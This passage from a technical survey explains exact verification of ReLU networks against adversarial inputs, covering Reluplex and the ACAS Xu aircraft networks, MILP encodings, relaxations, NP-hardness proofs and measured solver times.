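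Katz and colleagues give each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The pair can temporarily violate the ReLU equation, just as a variable in simplex can temporarily go outside its limits. The algorithm first repairs variables that are outside their limits, then repairs ReLU pairs that violate the equation by changing either the input or the output. The table shows one possible run on the two-input network with ε = 1.5, checking whether r can reach 2.5.

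| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | r | Next repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | r is below 2.5 |
| Raise r by raising h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | h1 should equal max(0, z1) |
| Raise z1 by raising x1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | x1 is above 1.5 |
| Lower x1 and raise x2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | h2 should equal max(0, z2) |
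| Raise h2 and let r rise | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | none |

The run ends at (1.5, 1), an adversarial example with a margin of −0.5, without assuming that any neuron was on or off. At ε = 1 no assignment works, and this kind of repair could go on for ever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair. When a pair's count reaches five, the solver splits the problem into one case where that neuron is on and one where it is off. Katz and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment. If one case leads to a contradiction, the solver backtracks and tries the other. The method is complete because splitting on every ReLU would cover all the activation patterns, but it often needs far fewer splits.

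Two further techniques reduce the number of splits. During the search, Reluplex uses the equations to derive tighter limits on variables. If these show that a neuron's input must be positive, the neuron is on in every remaining solution and needs no split. On the aircraft networks described below, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others. Reluplex also traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it. If the search is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from the fifth, the solver can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once instead of trying the alternatives to each.

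The Reluplex implementation uses floating-point numbers, because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of pivots. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds its equations from the originals if the error is above one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them. A certificate from Reluplex is therefore a proof only if rounding errors have not changed the result.

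### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes as too large for existing aircraft computers. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude band. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually choose the highest.

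Most of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked concern large sets of situations, such as every encounter in which the other aircraft is directly ahead, rather than adversarial examples. An input that violates such a property is a counterexample. In both cases, the solver looks for an input in a given set that leads to a forbidden output.

The first test compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple questions, each with a time limit of four hours. Every question had a solution, so the solvers never had to prove that none existed. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds and the other in 93 seconds. Of four general SMT solvers, two solved two questions each and two solved none. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. Its logs showed that it timed out on exactly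 the questions where it could not avoid case splits.

Proofs took much longer. One property requires the score for "no turn needed" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 2.7 hours each on average and 1.5 million splits in total. Another property, about aircraft directly ahead, took about five minutes per network. Counterexamples could also be slow to find. The solver took eleven hours to find a situation in which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. That search went at most 69 splits deep, although the network has 300 ReLUs.

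Katz and colleagues also tested for adversarial examples around five inputs to one of the networks, using ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows three of the inputs. "None" means Reluplex proved that no adversarial example exists.

| Input | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | none, 57 s | none, 609 s | found, 24 s | found, 239 s | found, 135 s |
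| Point 3 | none, 1 s | none, 53 s | none, 99 s | none, 436 s | none, 863 s |
| Point 5 | none, 6 s | none, 221 s | none, 1,331 s | none, 4,344 s | none, 14,560 s |

For point 5, the proof took more than 2,000 times as long on the same network when the budget was ten times as large. For point 1, the slowest test was the proof at 0.025, just below the budget at which an adversarial example appeared. The minimum distortion for point 1 is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05.

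These networks became a standard test for verification methods, but the proofs are about the networks, not the safety of the aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that most such work checks a single piece of advice, whereas avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft respond. They analysed the complete loop of advice and aircraft response and found the prototype unsafe, even though they assumed perfect sensors, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight.

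### One binary variable per ReLU

Reluplex needed a purpose-built solver. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, can express the same problem in a form that existing commercial software accepts. It is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode a ReLU, one adds a binary variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the neuron's input z always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four inequalities are enough:

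1. h ≥ 0
2. h ≥ z
3. h ≤ u · a
4. h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

With a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, which together with the first makes h zero. The second then requires z to be zero or negative, as it should be when the neuron is off. The fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which holds anyway because z is never below l. With a = 1, the fourth becomes h ≤ z, which together with the second makes h equal to z. The first then requires z to be zero or positive, and the third becomes h ≤ u, which holds anyway. The four inequalities therefore allow exactly the pairs of z and h that the ReLU produces.

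Three papers described versions of this encoding: *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017), *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017), and *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017). Fischetti and Jo, who state that their encoding was not new, write the neuron's input as the difference between a positive part and a negative part, and use the binary variable to force one of the two to zero. The versions also differ in their limits. Lomuscio and Maganti use one large constant M for the whole network in place of both u and −l, while Cheng and colleagues use a separate M for each neuron. Fischetti and Jo allow different limits on the two sides, as the inequalities above do.

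The limits must be wide enough. Setting M = 1 for the two-input network at ε = 1 would exclude the input (1, 1), where z1 is 2, and could produce a false certificate. Limits that are too wide can make the search much longer, but they do not make the answer wrong.

Lomuscio and Maganti used the encoding to check a network with three hidden layers that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. They had the solver search a range of positions, speeds and angles, all with the pole leaning right, for a state where the network's score for pushing right did not exceed its score for pushing left by at least 100. The solver found none. To guard against rounding, they let each ReLU constraint be off by a tiny amount and had the solver minimise the total of these amounts. This makes the solver less likely to miss a real counterexample, but it may return one that the network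 does not quite produce.

Cheng and colleagues wanted one number for the whole network instead of one for each image, so they made the original input a variable too. Their program contains the network's constraints twice, once for the original input and once for the altered one, and minimises the sum of the absolute changes. Their measure is the smallest change that brings at least two other classes level with the original class or above it. Inputs almost on a boundary between classes would push the result towards zero, so Cheng and colleagues exclude them by requiring the original class to be at least α times as probable as any other. A linear program cannot contain the exponentials used to calculate probabilities, but this condition is equivalent to a lead of at least ln α in the logits. For a network with 27 inputs and 15 neurons, the measure for one class rose from 0.15 at α = 1.1 to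 1.27 at α = 1.7. Katz and colleagues had also tried a test with two copies of the network, but it succeeded only on small networks.

Fischetti and Jo searched directly for adversarial examples. Their smallest network had three hidden layers of eight neurons and recognised about 93% of MNIST digits. They looked for the smallest total change that would make the network read a 0 as a 5, a 1 as a 6 and so on, with the wrong digit's output at least 20% higher than every other output. Changing two or three pixels was often enough. They could also limit each pixel's change to 0.2 by adding one inequality per pixel, and the solver then spread the changes over more pixels. In a penalty method, each such condition would need another term and weight. But computing time became a problem on networks with only a few dozen neurons.

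Gurobi's poor results in the Reluplex comparison therefore call for some caution. Lomuscio and Maganti, who used the same solver, argued that Katz and colleagues had given it an inefficient encoding, and said their own easily handled more than 500 ReLUs. The two groups tested different networks, so this did not settle whether the encoding caused the poor results. Tjeng and colleagues, however, later built a MILP solver that was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding minimum distortions.

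### The triangle relaxation

A MILP solver first lets each binary variable a take any value from 0 to 1. This turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, called a relaxation, that allows every solution of the original problem and some that the original rules out. The relaxation's smallest margin can be lower than the true one but never higher, so a positive value certifies that no adversarial example exists in the region searched.

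To see what the relaxation allows for one neuron, one can eliminate a. The third inequality requires a to be at least h/u, and the fourth requires it to be at most (z − l − h)/(−l). A suitable value of a exists only if the first number is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

h ≤ u · (z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, this is the area below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU follows the two lower edges. Tjeng and colleagues trace this triangle to Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). Ehlers added a linear approximation of the whole network to the constraints and used a separate logic solver to choose which neurons are on. He reported that the method was much faster but fragile, and that it often timed out on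 difficult properties.

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron is tighter without other information. A relaxation of several neurons together can be tighter than a separate triangle for each. In the two-input network, z1 and z2 depend on the same inputs, and two separate triangles leave out some of the constraints this places on h1 and h2.

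### A search tree with five nodes

At ε = 1, both z1 and z2 can range from −2 to 2, so the upper edge of each triangle is h = 1 + z/2. The relaxed rival score can be as high as 2 + (z1 + z2)/2, which equals 2 + x1 and reaches 3 at x1 = 1. The smallest relaxed margin is therefore −0.5. One input that attains it is (1, 0), where the relaxation sets h1 and h2 to 1.5 and both binary variables to 0.75. In the real network, each neuron outputs 1 there, so the margin is 0.5. The relaxation therefore gives neither an adversarial example nor a certificate.

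The solver then uses branch and bound. It picks a binary variable with a fractional value, creates one subproblem with the variable set to 1 and another with it set to 0, and solves the relaxation of each. It discards a subproblem if its bound is no better than the best real solution so far. Here the solver already has a real solution, since running the network on (1, 0) gives a margin of 0.5. Fischetti and Jo point out that this is an unusual advantage of neural networks, because finding any valid solution is hard in many other MILPs. A gradient attack can therefore supply a good starting solution.

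| Subproblem | Smallest relaxed margin | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed (the root) | −0.5 | (1, 0) | split on z1 |
| h1 on | −0.5 | (1, 1) | split on z2 |
| h1 off | 0.5 | (1, −1) | closed |
| h1 on, h2 on | 0.5 | (1, 0) | closed |
| h1 on, h2 off | 0.5 | (1, 1) | closed |

No remaining subproblem can have a margin below 0.5, so 0.5 is the exact minimum and no adversarial example exists at ε = 1. The tree has five nodes, one more than the four activation patterns, so branch and bound saves no work on a network this small. It saves work on larger networks by closing branches early, as it did here when a single linear program covered both states of h2 with h1 off. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, closing a branch near the root can rule out an enormous number of patterns.

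The limits l and u affect how early a branch closes. With M = 10 instead of the true limit of 2, the upper edge of each triangle becomes h = 5 + z/2 and the root's bound falls from −0.5 to −8.5. The branch with h1 off then has a bound of −3.5 and needs another split, so the tree grows to seven nodes and covers all four patterns separately. Cheng and colleagues warn of this and recommend keeping M small.

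Whether the solver has to split also depends on the perturbation budget ε. For any ε, the root's bound is 2.5 − 3ε, whereas the true smallest margin is 2.5 − 2ε. At ε = 0.8 the bound is 0.1, which certifies that no adversarial example exists without any split. At ε = 1.5 the bound is −2, and the relaxed solution lies at x1 = 1.5, where the real margin is −0.5 whatever the value of x2. The solver has then found an adversarial example at the root and can stop if the question is only whether one exists. Between about 0.83 and 1.25, no adversarial example exists, but the root's bound is negative, so the solver has to split to prove it.

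Fixing every binary variable at its value for one input restricts the search to that input's linear region, as in the 2016 program, while relaxing them all gives the triangles. *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Cai and Serra, 2024) combines the two in a search that needs no tree. It starts from the relaxation's solution, finds the best input in that solution's linear region, steps slightly past it into the next region and repeats until the result stops improving. In a test on 50 MNIST images, with a network of two hidden layers of 500 neurons and an hour per image, this search's result was better than Gurobi's by at least 1% in 68% of cases, and Gurobi's was better by at least 1% in 30%. In 10% of cases the search found an adversarial example and Gurobi did not.

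## Why solver cost grows: hardness proofs and measured times

Each additional unstable neuron doubles the maximum number of activation patterns, so 40 unstable neurons allow up to about a trillion. Many of these patterns may never occur for any input. In the two-input network, each neuron switches on or off along a line in the input plane. A third neuron in the same layer would add a third line, and three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns could not occur. Twenty neurons in one layer with two inputs can produce at most 211 regions.

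Depth can raise the count much faster. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, in which each layer has two neurons and computes

2 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − ½).

The result rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the range and falls back to 0 over the second. A second identical layer turns this peak into two, and a third makes four. Ten such layers contain 20 neurons and divide the input range into 1,024 linear regions, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons can divide it into at most 21.

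A clever method might find the answer without checking every region, so a large number of regions doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Hardness proofs instead show that a method that is fast on every network would also give a fast way to solve problems for which nobody has found one in decades.

### From a logical formula to a network

The Reluplex paper contains a proof of this kind. Katz and colleagues consider a ReLU network with linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, and ask whether any input satisfies all the constraints. They claim that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time procedure can translate every problem in NP into it.

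To prove the second statement, it is enough to translate one problem that is already known to be NP-hard. Katz and colleagues use 3-SAT, which concerns formulas such as

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d).

Each bracket is a clause with three terms, and each term is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. In this formula, adapted from *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), every clause is true when a and d are false and b and c are true.

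The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not a" as 1 − a. For each clause, it adds up the values of the three terms and computes

1 − max(0, 1 − sum).

This is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if any of them is 1. The ReLU keeps it from exceeding 1 when two or three terms are 1. The network's output is the total over all clauses. With three clauses, the constraint is that the output equals 3.

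| a, b, c, d | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If every input is 0 or 1, the output reaches the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfiable. But a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, and with these the output can reach the number of clauses even when the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, the formula made of all eight possible clauses over three variables is unsatisfiable, because every choice of true and false violates exactly one clause. Yet if all three inputs are ½, the terms in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause gives 1 and the output is 8.

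The translation therefore needs something to force each input to 0 or 1. Linear constraints can't do this directly, because they can only describe a convex set, and a convex set that contains 0 and 1 also contains everything in between. Katz and colleagues added a small group of neurons for each input x, which computes

max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ)

for a very small δ, and required the result to lie between 0 and δ. They stated that this holds only if x is within δ of 0 or 1.

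### Two repairs and a simpler network

That statement is wrong, as Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out. With δ = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are zero, so the result is within the permitted range. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes the test, and the added neurons exclude nothing. Sälzer and Lange replace them with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

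and require the result to be zero. The first two terms add up to the distance between x and ½, so the result is zero only at 0 and 1. At x = ½ it is −½.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues proposed the satisfying input itself as the short proof, since running it through the network is quick, but they did not show that a satisfying input with a reasonable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, a linear program can check in polynomial time whether any input with that pattern meets the constraints. This argument also shows that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. Neither flaw affects the conclusion, and Sälzer and Lange note that Katz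 and colleagues later repaired the first one in a different way.

The repaired proof uses networks with several layers, but hardness doesn't depend on this. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, when the inputs range over a box and the output must equal a given number. Their network computes

y = (sum of |x − ½| over all variables) − (sum of max(0, 1 − sum of terms) over all clauses).

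Each |x − ½| takes two ReLUs and each clause takes one, so the formula above needs eleven. With four variables, the first part of y is at most 2, and it reaches 2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second part subtracts a positive amount unless every clause is satisfied. The output can therefore equal 2 only if the formula is satisfiable.

One more step turns this into a search for an adversarial example. The rival class scores y, and the correct class always scores 1.5. The search starts from the input where all four variables are ½. There y is 0, so the margin is 1.5 and the label is correct. An ℓ∞ budget of ½ lets every input range from 0 to 1. If the formula is satisfiable, some input in this box gives y = 2 and a margin of −0.5. If it is not satisfiable, y never rises above 1. At any corner of the box, at least one clause is violated, which takes a full point off y, and moving inputs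 away from the corner to reduce that penalty loses at least as much in the first sum as it gains. The smallest margin is then at least 0.5. A program that decided every such adversarial problem in polynomial time could therefore do the same for every 3-SAT formula. The network for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 600 ReLUs.

The problem remains hard when the budget is small, because multiplying the weights on the inputs by 100, and shifting the constants to match, shrinks the same problem into a box with a budget of 0.005. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves more generally that certifying a limit on the output of a network with one hidden layer is hard for any fixed input region that has an interior, and for any fixed limit. It credits Weng and colleagues with a 2018 proof for networks with one output and any number of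 hidden layers. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem remains NP-hard with ordinary weights, even when all weights and constants come from three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

Approximating the minimum distortion is also hard in the worst case. With two changes to the network above, even a very rough estimate of the minimum distortion would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. First, two extra neurons per input clip it to the range from 0 to 1, so that changes beyond this range have no effect on y. Second, one more neuron adds a term to the rival's score that stays at zero until the first input reaches 1,000, and then rises. The minimum ℓ∞ distortion is then at most ½ if the formula is satisfiable and at least 999.5 if it isn't. An algorithm that always returned a distance between the true minimum and 1,000 times that minimum would return at most 500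 in the first case and at least 999.5 in the second. The same argument works for any fixed factor in place of 1,000. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

### Inputs, depth and width

In these proofs, the number of inputs grows with the size of the formula, so they leave open whether networks with few inputs are easier. Froese and colleagues answer this question by analysing the number of inputs, the number of layers and the width separately.

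A simple method lists all the network's linear regions and solves a linear program in each. The neurons of the first hidden layer divide the input space into pieces with flat boundaries. Within each piece, the inputs to the second layer's neurons are linear functions of the network's input, so these neurons divide the piece further, again with flat boundaries. The same happens at each later hidden layer. With d inputs and at most n neurons per layer, each layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most about n to the power d. With h hidden layers, the total is at most about n to the power h · d, ignoring constant factors.

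For 50 neurons in one hidden layer, this gives 2,500 regions with two inputs and about 312 million with five. The aircraft networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, an average of 50 per layer. The limit is then about 10⁵¹ regions, far fewer than the 10⁹⁰ patterns that 300 ReLUs allow in principle, but still too many to list.

Froese and colleagues' main result is that no method can do much better in general. They ask whether any input, with no budget restricting it, makes a network's output positive, and they translate a graph problem into this question. Each node in the graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The resulting network has only k inputs, one per colour, and each input's value represents the node chosen for that colour. The nodes are numbered so that no two pairs have the same sum,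 which means the sum of two inputs identifies both nodes. For k = 3, the network's maximum output is 6 if three such nodes exist and at most 5 if they don't.

Because the number of inputs stays this small, a fast method for networks with few inputs would also quickly find small groups of connected nodes. Froese and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of layers, the running time must grow roughly like n to a power proportional to d. This rules out a time such as 2ᵈ · n², where the power of n stays fixed as inputs are added. For n = 100 and d = 5, 2ᵈ · n² is 320,000 steps, while nᵈ is 10 billion. The conclusion depends on the exponential time hypothesis, an unproven but widely used assumption that no algorithm for 3-SAT is substantially faster than exponential in the number of variables.

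| What has a fixed limit | What may grow | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ReLUs | Inputs | Polynomial |
| Inputs and layers | Width | Polynomial, but with an exponent of about h · d |
| One hidden layer | Inputs and width | NP-hard |
| One input | Layers | NP-hard |

In theory, therefore, increasing width alone adds the least difficulty, while increasing depth makes the problem NP-hard even with a single input. The polynomial case in the second row is of no practical use for image classifiers, because with 784 inputs the exponent is at least 784.

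### Measured times on small digit classifiers

Fischetti and Jo measured how a MILP solver performs as networks grow. They trained five MNIST classifiers of different shapes, each with an accuracy of 93–96%, and ran 100 searches on each for the adversarial example with the smallest total change in pixel values. They ran CPLEX, a commercial solver, on a four-core notebook with a limit of 300 seconds per search. "Solved" means that CPLEX found an adversarial example and proved that none was closer. The last two columns show the same searches after a preparatory step that computed tighter bounds on each neuron's values, excluding the time for that step.

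| Neurons per hidden layer | ReLUs | Solved | Average nodes | Average time | Solved, tighter limits | Average time, tighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 100% | 1,903 | 1.0 s | 100% | 0.6 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 97% | 77,878 | 48.2 s | 100% | 7.5 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 46 | 64% | 228,632 | 158.5 s | 100% | 12.1 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 54 | 24% | 282,694 | 263.0 s | 98% | 43.9 s |
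| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 7% | 193,725 | 290.9 s | 67% | 171.1 s |

Doubling the number of ReLUs from 24 to 48 made the basic search take 48 times as long. Adding a layer of eight neurons to the third network cut the share of solved searches from 64% to 24%. The averages for the larger networks understate the true times, because an unfinished search counts as 300 seconds. Searches on two networks not in the table, with 104 and 186 ReLUs, took an hour or more.

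The network with 46 ReLUs took more than three times as long as the one with 48, although it has fewer layers, so the number of ReLUs doesn't fully explain the time. Fischetti and Jo trained only one network of each shape, so the difference could come from the 46-ReLU network's wider first layer or from the particular weights.

These searches were also harder than a typical robustness test. Each pixel could take any value from black to white, so the solver had to consider every possible image, and most ReLUs were probably unstable. A small perturbation budget would have fixed many of them as active or inactive before the search began. Reluplex's proofs for the aircraft networks were much faster at small budgets.

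A related search failed at similar network sizes. In *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021) used Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, to help detect whether someone had tampered with a network's weights after its owner uploaded it to a cloud service. The solver looked for an input on which the original and a tampered network would give clearly different outputs. This search involves the same ReLUs as a search for adversarial examples, although the input it looks for isn't one. It is harder in one respect, because the changes to the weights are also unknown and the constraints multiply them by neuron values.

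Docena and colleagues tested networks that classified traffic signs in images of 14 × 14 pixels. The search took 71 seconds on a network with three hidden layers of 30, 20 and 10 neurons, but ran out of resources on one with layers of 40, 20 and 20. A network with layers of 50, 30 and 10 was still solvable, although it had 90 ReLUs, compared with 80 in the one that failed. They observed that the solver had the most difficulty when the layers near the output were larger. It failed on all three remaining networks, which had 100, 120 and 180 ReLUs.

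They then guided the search with training data. They checked whether each ReLU was more often on or off across the training images, and fixed it in that state. If the solver found no solution within 20 seconds, they released the ReLU whose behaviour was least consistent and tried again. This found solutions for five of the six networks, all but the one with 180 ReLUs. Solving time no longer rose with network size. The network with 120 ReLUs took 36 seconds, less than any of the smaller ones, because the solver found a solution on the second attempt. The smallest network needed six attempts and 111 seconds, longer than it had taken without the guidance.

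### Where the time goes

The running time of branch and bound is the number of nodes in the search tree multiplied by the average time per node, and both tend to rise with network size. Dividing the average nodes by the average times in Fischetti and Jo's basic searches gives about 1,900 nodes per second for the smallest of the five networks, then 1,600, 1,400, 1,100 and 670 as the networks get larger. The largest network's tree has fewer nodes than the fourth's only because the solver processed nodes more slowly before time ran out.

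The time per search node rises because the linear program solved there grows with the network. Every unstable ReLU adds a binary variable and four inequalities, and the equations contain all the network's weights. Doubling the width of two neighbouring fully connected layers quadruples the number of weights between them, so the linear program can grow faster than the number of neurons.

The number of nodes matters more than the time per node in these measurements. Between the first two networks, the number of nodes rose 41-fold, while the time per node rose by less than a fifth. The number of nodes grows partly because a larger network usually has more unstable neurons, and so more possible splits. The bounds also become looser in deeper layers, so the solver has to split more often before it can close a branch.

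The two-input network shows how loose bounds create extra work. Suppose its margin, 2.5 − h1 − h2, is the input to a ReLU in a further layer. At ε = 1, the true margin lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so this new neuron is always on. The simplest bounding method treats h1 and h2 separately. Each can reach 2, so the method gives a lower bound of −1.5, even though h1 and h2 can't both be 2 for the same input. The triangle relaxation accounts for their shared inputs, but its lower bound is still negative, at −0.5. With either method, the stable neuron looks unstable, so the solver gives it an unnecessary binary variable.

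The error then spreads to the next layer. If a neuron adds up 50 values with weights of 0.2 or −0.2, and each value has a range of width 1, bounding each value separately gives the sum a range of width 10. The true range is often much narrower, because the values depend on the same inputs and can't all reach their extremes at once. Over three such layers, the computed range could widen a thousandfold, ignoring any narrowing by the ReLUs. More neurons then appear unstable, and their relaxations loosen the bounds in later layers further.

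Fischetti and Jo's results support this explanation. When they tightened the limits but kept the same networks and questions, the average number of nodes on the second network fell from 77,878 to 11,851. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) report a similar benefit in Marabou, a current verification program. It solved 49% more problems when it relaxed small groups of selected neurons together.

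### What the proofs predict about trained networks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case over an unlimited family of networks, so it sets no minimum time for any particular network. The measured searches were far from the worst case. The smallest of Fischetti and Jo's networks allows about 16.8 million activation patterns, but its average search tree had 1,903 nodes. Katz and colleagues expected this gap, because solvers for logical formulas also often work well in practice even though the general problem is hard.

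*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hardness does not depend on the weights having exact values. The proof adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and constant in networks whose original weights lie between −1 and 1. No exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on every one of these noisy networks unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP quickly, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

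In such a proof, the noise in thousands of weights can add up and change the answer, so Soltanalian starts from a stronger hardness result. It is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. A network with four ReLUs per clause has a maximum output equal to one third of the number of clauses that can be true together. For 600 clauses, the maximum is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. A threshold of 190 is at least 10 away from the maximum in both cases, while the average total effect of the noise is at most about 5. Both numbers grow in proportion to the size of the formula, so the noise almost never changes the answer.

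This removes one explanation for why trained networks might be easy, but it doesn't show that they are hard, and Soltanalian explicitly doesn't claim that it does. The same paper also shows that the number of ReLUs alone is a poor guide to difficulty. To check the formula for the maximum, Soltanalian used a MILP solver, which found the exact optimum for networks of this kind with up to 188 ReLUs. These had only four to seven inputs, while Fischetti and Jo's solver usually failed to finish within five minutes on a classifier with 70 ReLUs and 784 inputs. The comparison is loose, because the tasks and time limits differed, but it agrees with the theory that networks with few inputs can reach only a small share of the patterns.

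The proofs also don't explain why finding an adversarial example is usually faster than certifying that none exists. In the worst case, finding one is as hard as finding a satisfying assignment for a 3-SAT formula. The practical difference depends on how common adversarial examples are. Suppose a network has 40 unstable neurons, all trillion patterns are reachable, and 1% of them contain an adversarial example. A solver that tried patterns at random would need about 100 attempts on average. If no pattern contained one, the solver would have to exclude all trillion, which is practical only if it can exclude them in very large groups. If exactly one pattern contained an example, finding it could take almost as long as certifying that none exists.

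A solver can therefore time out after finding a valid adversarial example. In Fischetti and Jo's searches, it had to find the closest adversarial example and prove that no other was closer. On the largest of their five networks, the average gap between the best distance found and the best lower bound was 71.8% with the basic encoding. Someone who needed only one misclassified image could have stopped at the first solution, but certifying that no adversarial example existed within a given budget would have required the lower bound to rise above that budget.

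## Fewer integer variables through tighter bounds, from 2017

A MILP solver has less to search if it starts with lower and upper limits on each neuron's input. In the encoding with one binary variable per ReLU, these limits are the constants l and u. If u is zero or negative, the neuron's output is always zero, and if l is zero or positive, the output always equals the input. Such neurons are called stable and need no binary variable. Unstable neurons still need one, but tighter limits shrink the triangles in their linear relaxations.

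Fischetti and Jo had already solved more of their problems by using tighter bounds, but this required a long preparatory step. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake shortened this step enough to use the approach on much larger networks.

### Three ways to compute the limits

The fastest method is interval arithmetic, which combines the limits on a neuron's inputs as if all the inputs could reach their extremes at once. For the upper limit, it multiplies each positive weight by the highest value of its input and each negative weight by the lowest. For the lower limit, it does the reverse. This method gave the two-input network's margin a lower limit of −1.5 at ε = 1.

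Interval arithmetic is exact in the first layer, because the inputs in a box can all reach their extremes together. In later layers it ignores how the neurons' values are related. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one input x between 0 and 1. Two neurons receive x + 2 and −x + 2, and the next layer adds their outputs. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 3 to 5 for the sum. But both neurons are always on, so the x terms cancel and the sum is always 4. The paper's improved version of interval arithmetic cancels such terms wherever neurons are always on.

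A slower method replaces every unstable ReLU in the earlier layers with its triangle relaxation and solves one linear program for each bound. The slowest method keeps the binary variables and solves a MILP for each bound. The table shows the lower bound on the margin from each method.

| Method | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.1 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Linear program | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
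| Full MILP (exact) | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If the margin were the input to another ReLU, that neuron would be on at all three budgets. Interval arithmetic proves this only at 0.6, and the linear program only at 0.6 and 0.8. The full MILP proves it at all three, but computing each bound may take a long search in a deep network. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a solver can stop this search early and still use the best bound it has proved so far.

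### Progressive tightening and the restricted region

Tjeng and colleagues' method, progressive tightening, starts with interval arithmetic and uses linear programs only for neurons whose range still includes zero. Once a ReLU is known to be stable, a more precise range would not change the MILP. In the example above, the solver would stop after interval arithmetic at ε = 0.6 and solve a linear program at ε = 0.8. First-layer neurons, which account for 3,136 of the 4,804 ReLUs in one of their digit classifiers, never need a linear program.

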